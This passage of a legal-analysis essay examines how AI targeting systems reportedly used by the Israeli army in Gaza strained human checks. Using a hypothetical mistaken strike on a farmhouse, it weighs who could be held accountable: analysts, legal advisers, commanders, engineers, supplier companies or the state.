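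The army was under pressure to strike more. Ben Daniel relays an Israeli press account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said that he didn't care about targets. If the account is accurate, the approval procedure was limiting the bombing at that point, as Mimran would want. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, had already written in a book that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in producing targets.

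Ben Daniel concludes that we learn very little from human approval once officers approve targets in seconds. Mimran maintains that AI has not changed the basic principle that a commander decides. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) is closer to Ben Daniel's view and argues that speed and scale restructure human judgment itself. Mimran and his critics can both be right, because a commander can still be the person who approves a target even when the approval involves little judgment.

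### Reported practice in Gaza

The most damaging account of the checks is Abraham's investigation of Lavender. As Mimran and Dahan summarise it, officers spent an average of 20 seconds on each person the system marked and checked only the person's sex, although the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Wolf explains that the army knew of no female operatives, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The check would catch that mistake but miss every man the system had wrongly marked. Abraham's sources put the list at 37,000 men. If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of them were listed by mistake, although being on the list is not the same as being attacked.

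The Post's sources described a similar decline. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources. Two of the Post's sources said that when the war began, the army started to accept one piece of human intelligence in support of a Lavender prediction instead of two. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another source thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

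Mimran and Dahan called the 20-second account alarming if accurate. They answer that it describes a very preliminary step, after which the target room still examines the proposal. Mimran repeated in 2026 that the army uses the systems only in the intelligence-gathering phase. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. Elliott notes that the army has not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. He thinks the Israeli accounts describe how the procedure should work, while the soldiers describe how it worked in the first weeks. This is the most plausible way to reconcile them.

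Most of the soldiers are anonymous, and Cox dismissed such testimony as hearsay. Abraham and Szor (2026) add more testimony in *‘NAZA’*, which describes their documentary of the same name. The film is based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One said he had cleared hundreds of strikes on homes where he knew families were going about their lives. The army rejected the testimonies (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026). The Post's reporters had interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, so the claim that checks were weakened no longer depends on Abraham alone, though some of the sources may be the same.

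Abraham's reporting also supports Mimran on one point. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* quotes a source from the Lavender investigation who said that a strike remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage" after the human check, so the 20-second check was not always the last review of a target. But that examination estimates how many other people will die with the suspect. Unless people in the target room also check again whether he is a fighter, they won't catch a wrong identification.

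### Why the early phase matters

Wolf argues that an army must take precautions to verify a target at every stage of using such a system, including those before any analyst sees a name. The army first decides which class of people it may lawfully attack, such as active members of Hamas's armed wing. It then chooses a method for sorting people into that class, selects the features the method will use, and does the sorting. Finally, it identifies and locates the person. Wolf illustrates this with the press account of Lavender, without endorsing it.

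An error in the choice of features can survive all four of Mimran's stages. The Post reported that changing address or phone number often could raise a person's Lavender score. That might be a useful sign in peacetime, but it describes a great many civilians in a war that drives families from one shelter to another. An analyst who sees only a name and a high score can't correct for this. Someone has to test the features again when conditions change, or raise the score at which the system proposes a person. Wolf accepts that human oversight remains essential, but finds that precautions the operator doesn't control are possible and sometimes necessary. So Mimran's answer that the tools belong to an early phase is not very reassuring, because a mistake there affects every later check.

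The army also uses software outside that phase. Mimran and Dahan say that Fire Factory helps plan strikes. The Post also described a program that estimated civilian presence for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided that number by the district's normal population. A building showed green at an occupancy of 25 percent or less, and the case could then go to a commander. If 2,000 people remained in a district of 10,000, the result would be 20 percent, and the invented house would show green even with all six of the family at home. The method also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, defended such tools in the Jerusalem Post, saying that AI can help planners choose a weapon and an angle of attack that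 spare the neighbouring buildings. AI can help in this way only if the army knows who is in those buildings.

The commander still has to decide how many civilian deaths are too many. Mimran told the Post that in 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level terrorist. For the war that began in 2023, the Israeli group Breaking the Silence cited soldiers who put the figure at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member, and Fortune cited a reported limit of 15 or 20. The IDF says it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive harm. None of these numbers is a legal limit, since proportionality depends on the advantage expected from each attack. But the 2014 figure would have ruled out the strike on the battalion commander because of the family of six, while under the later figure the army could have accepted their deaths to kill someone far less important. People set both limits,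 so Mimran's requirement of a human decision would not have prevented the change.

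## Finding who is responsible when a recommended target was wrong

Mimran's third condition is that someone can explain an attack and answer for it. DailyAI's *Israel deploys advanced AI onto the battlefield* quotes him on the difficulty: if the AI makes a mistake and isn't explainable, "then who do we blame for the mistake?"

Suppose a system flags a farmhouse as a rocket storage site. A van has stopped there on three nights, and drone images show long metal tubes in the yard. An analyst confirms the finding, a legal adviser clears the strike and a commander orders it. The tubes are irrigation pipes, and the bomb kills five members of a family.

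### Mistake, breach or war crime

The deaths alone don't prove that anyone broke the law. If the analyst checked the images against an independent source, and a reasonable commander would have believed both, the strike was an honest mistake and probably lawful.

Now suppose a drone was free that afternoon and one pass would have shown the farmer laying the pipes in a field, but nobody asked for the drone. The army then probably breached the duty of precautions. However, careless verification is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

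A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Two offences in the Statute could apply here, at least in an international armed conflict. The first is intentionally directing an attack at civilians, and the second is launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who sincerely believed the farmhouse was full of rockets did not mean to attack civilians, so a court would acquit him of the first offence even if his belief was careless. He could be guilty of the second if he knew the family was at home and expected to destroy only a few rifles.

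Many cases of careless reliance on software would breach the law without being crimes. Courts differ on the state of mind a crime requires. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. ICC judges have generally read their own Statute to require that the accused either meant the result or was virtually certain of it.

Virtual certainty is harder to rule out when one person orders many strikes. An officer who knows Lavender's reported error rate and approves one strike on its recommendation takes a 10 percent risk, far short of virtual certainty. A general who orders fifty such strikes without further checks can be 99.5 percent sure that at least one will be wrong, if the errors are independent. Prosecutors could argue that the general knew civilians would be hit. The defence would answer that he aimed every strike at a suspected fighter,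 and that the crime concerns what an attack is directed at. The defence's argument fits the wording better, but the result is uncomfortable, because the general would escape liability for this crime despite knowing more about the policy's effects than anyone who carried it out.

### The analyst, the legal adviser and the commander

International criminal law can hold people liable even if they never fire a weapon. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* lists the main grounds for liability, which include committing a crime through another person, instigating it, aiding and abetting it, and failing as a superior to prevent or punish it.

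An army can discipline an analyst who glanced at the tubes and moved on, because he did his job badly. To convict him of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show that he knew, or was virtually certain, that the building was only a home. If he recognised that the tubes were pipes but reported them as rockets because he wanted the family dead, he committed the crime through a commander who may be innocent.

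The legal adviser doesn't order the strike, so prosecutors would have to show that she knew the attack was unlawful and assisted it by clearing it. Wrong advice given in good faith isn't a crime, and she can only advise on the file she is given. If the file lists the target as "rocket store, confirmed" and omits that software made the first identification, she has little reason to ask for another drone pass.

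Mimran places responsibility on the commander, who makes the final decision. But the commander also relies on the file, and the better the earlier checks look on paper, the more reasonable his reliance becomes. His liability as a superior is also limited. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he should have known of his subordinates' crimes and failed to act, which is a lower standard than intent, but this applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. An analyst who was merely careless did not commit one, and the software is not a subordinate.

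Scharf and Bazzy (2026) call roughly this problem an accountability "chasm" in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*. They want judges to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability to these systems, and prefer this to strict liability, which holds a person responsible for the result regardless of fault. They are right to avoid strict liability, at least for prison sentences, because it would punish honest mistakes as well as careless ones. But judges who adapt command responsibility will have to decide whether it still requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Without that requirement, it would become a new offence of negligent command, which legislators would be better placed than judges to create.

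In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, who had left office as defence minister that month. The allegations include responsibility, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the court might examine the targeting software when judging whether those attacks breached the principle of distinction. The charge doesn't depend on AI, and to make it relevant prosecutors would need evidence that a system had contributed to a particular attack.

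### What a human in the loop adds

Since 2023, Mimran has called human involvement crucial for accountability. But in February 2024, he, Pacholska, Dahan and Trabucco conceded on Articles of War that accountability for battlefield mistakes is "virtually nonexistent", whether or not advanced technology caused them.

The four make this point to put worries about AI in proportion. It's a fair reply to anyone who thinks armies reliably held people to account before they had such software. But it also weakens one of Mimran's own reasons for insisting on a human. If officers who make mistakes are almost never held accountable, including an officer in the process doesn't produce accountability by itself.

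When a person approves each target, an investigator has somebody to question. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI identified the targets within a selected area. An investigator could ask whoever launched the drones why he chose that area, but nobody decided to kill those particular soldiers. In the farmhouse case, the investigator can ask the commander why he attacked this house, what he had read and what he would have needed to see to refuse. Being able to question him matters only if someone does so and the answers have consequences.

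Investigators may also blame the wrong person. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that targeting errors are likely to result from linked human and machine errors, so accountability has to cover the whole system of people and software. The commander who signed the order may be the easiest person to identify but have had the least chance of spotting the fault. Mimran's own doubt that human oversight is enough is consistent with this argument.

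### The engineers who built the system

Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) that legal commentary on the Israeli systems has largely overlooked the engineers who develop them. People decide whose data to label "Hamas operative" when training a system such as Lavender, and whether 90 percent accuracy in testing is good enough for use in targeting. Klonowska regards both decisions as legally crucial, although they look technical, and points out that engineers may continue to relabel data and update the software during a war.

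Much can depend on the choice of accuracy threshold. In a district of 10,000 buildings where 100 hold weapons, a system that classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly would find 90 of the weapons stores. It would also wrongly flag 990 of the other 9,900 buildings, and the farmhouse could easily be one of them. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, or one in twelve, would be right. An engineer could truthfully report 90 percent accuracy, and a commander who hears that figure will probably think that nine in ten recommendations are sound.

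Mimran and Dahan want designers to understand their system's limitations, but they do not propose criminal liability for them, "as the ultimate decision maker is the military commander". They are probably right about most engineers, who don't intend to harm civilians and know nothing about any particular strike. But the commander's final say isn't enough to rule out liability for everyone involved earlier, because criminal law often punishes people who help with a crime that somebody else decides to commit.

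Klonowska objects that international law doesn't account for the engineers' role, but she doesn't ask for prosecutions either. Mimran could accept her objection and still hold the commander responsible, though he would have to add engineers to his account of who must explain a decision. In the farmhouse case, the commander can explain why he trusted the recommendation, but only an engineer can explain why the system treated pipes as rockets.

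### Companies and their executives

When a company supplies the software, its engineers are outside the chain of command. *Contemporary accomplices?*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog in October 2026, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be criminally liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute, a question Mimran and Dahan dismissed in one sentence.

The Statute covers only natural persons, so the accused would be an executive or an engineer. *Of Code and Consequence* recounts that a proposal to include corporations failed when states negotiated the treaty. It also cites the Zyklon B case as an example of industrialists held personally responsible for their company's actions. In 1946 a British military court convicted the owner of a firm that had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, along with his deputy. The court acquitted the firm's gassing technician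 because he had no say over the deliveries.

An ICC prosecutor would face two obstacles in the farmhouse case. First, the supplier must have assisted a war crime, and an honest or merely careless strike isn't one. Second, the Statute requires an aider to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A supplier that keeps updating the software after reading credible reports of unlawful attacks may know what it is helping with, but it will say its purpose was to fulfil a contract. The Statute's separate rule on contributing to a group's crime would be more promising against a supplier that had received clear warnings, because knowledge of the group's criminal intention can be enough.

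The company itself is harder to hold responsible. Gauld (2025), in *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict*, observes that private companies develop most AI, while international law has traditionally governed states and, more recently, individuals. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Role of the Private Sector in Ensuring Respect for IHL*, the majority view is still that corporations in principle lack international legal personality and so can't have obligations under international law.

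The other possibility is national courts, where the tests depend on local law. Abolitionist Law Center's *Microsoft Corporation Provided with Notice of Exposure to Liability* (2025) says that Microsoft's assistance to Israel's military has exposed the company, its leadership and individual officers to civil and criminal liability. This is an advocacy group's allegation, not a court's finding. To use the same theory for the farmhouse strike, the family's relatives would have to connect a particular product to it, which they could hardly do without the army's records.

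Mimran has long worried about companies, mostly about how they are regulated. In 2023 he and Weinstein found it surprising that the IDF relied on private military companies, given the criticism of Israeli spyware firms. He told PKU Financial Review that companies should help develop norms, but warned against "over-privatization and fragmentation of authority and responsibility".

In 2025 he went further in *Microsoft in Ukraine*, an article in *Contemporary Conflicts*, a special issue of the University of Pennsylvania Journal of International Law. Its subtitle, "Reflections on New Duty Holders in International Law", gives companies a more demanding role than contributing to rule-making, because a duty holder can breach its duty. If he means binding duties under international law, he disagrees with the majority view, which is that corporations do not have them.

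The idea has not changed whom Mimran holds responsible for a strike. In *JUSTICE* in 2026, he cites the article in a footnote about the role of human rights law and international law where private companies are involved in armed conflict. His main text proposes no liability for a company whose software recommends the wrong house, and still leaves the final decision with the commander. Duties for companies would be compatible with his position, since a supplier could be required to disclose its error rates while the commander remained responsible for the attack. He has not yet set out such a duty for targeting software.

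### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* sets out the two conditions for state responsibility in the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. Armed forces are organs of the state, so their conduct is attributable to it whether or not they used AI.

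The farmhouse strike is therefore attributable to the state. Relatives would not need to show which of the analyst, the adviser and the commander was at fault, or prove that any of them had a guilty mind. If the engineers were soldiers, as in the unit that built the Gospel, their choices also count as the state's conduct. If a company wrote the software, the army's failure to test it before relying on it still counts as the state's conduct.

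The relatives must still prove a breach, and harm to civilians alone doesn't establish a violation of the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Zigane, citing the +972 investigation of Lavender, too quickly treats the harm that the IDF's use of AI caused to civilians as such a violation. The reported weakening of checks is better evidence, especially of a failure to take precautions.

State responsibility is also hard to enforce. Zigane explains that the basic rules of IHL are owed to the international community as a whole. Any state may therefore invoke a breach, according to Zigane, and respond with lawful measures such as suspending arms exports or restricting access to digital infrastructure. Zigane attributes states' reluctance to do so to alliances, military ties and the arms trade. A state that knowingly helps another commit violations can also be responsible, and Zigane thinks US aid to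 Israel seems to meet the conditions.

Mimran says little about any of this in his writings on the Israeli systems. He insists that states must be able to explain every decision, but does not say what the state owes when the decision was wrong. The omission is surprising because state responsibility covers careless strikes, which criminal law mostly does not.

### Investigating the strike

Mimran bases the duty to investigate potential violations on both IHL and human rights law. In the farmhouse case, an investigator has to find out what the analyst and commander knew, what they could feasibly have learned, and why the system flagged the house. The investigator can learn much about the first two from interviews and intelligence files, but may find no clear answer to the third if the system can't produce an explanation for its output.

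Without that answer, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the analyst missed an obvious flaw or nobody could have seen it. Mimran and Dahan add that opacity makes it harder to prevent the same mistake from recurring. If the tubes triggered the flag, every farm with irrigation pipes may be on the target list, and the army needs to know that before its next strike. The source information that the Gospel reportedly gives analysts wouldn't show what triggered the flag.

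Investigators can test a system they don't fully understand, so Mimran overstated the problem when he said in 2023 that the black-box effect prevents "any possibility of oversight or justification". Investigators can rerun the system on the original data, remove the tubes from the images and see whether the flag disappears, which they can't do with an analyst's memory. But the test works only if the army has kept the data and the version of the software it used that day.

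What Mimran wants commanders to know implies that several records should be preserved, though none of his texts lists them. His critics suggest others. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, published a call to require that algorithms be disclosed in reviews after a strike.

| Record | What it would show about the farmhouse | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, image dates and intercepts | What the analyst and commander could have noticed | Mimran, who wants commanders to consider them before an attack |
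| The data feeding the system, their weights and known weaknesses | Whether the tubes probably drove the recommendation | Mimran, as knowledge that commanders need |
| Each separate approval, with its time and reasons | Who checked the finding, and how | Mimran and Dahan for the approvals; they don't mention times or reasons |
| Training labels and accuracy threshold, and who chose them | Whether the fault arose before the analyst saw the file | An inference from Klonowska, who notes that armies often don't expect engineers to trace their choices |
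| The software version and its exact inputs and output | Whether a rerun produces the same mistake | An inference from Klonowska's point about updates during use |
| The algorithm, disclosed to reviewers | Whether the army's explanation is true | Responsible Statecraft |

The army would hold nearly all of these records, and it has an interest in what they show. The article in Responsible Statecraft therefore also calls for independent investigations with binding access, modelled on the rules for aviation accidents. That model is better suited to finding a faulty label or threshold than to finding a culprit, because aviation investigators try to prevent the next accident and expressly do not apportion blame. An army that adopted it would still need a separate inquiry into whether the analyst or the commander had broken the law.
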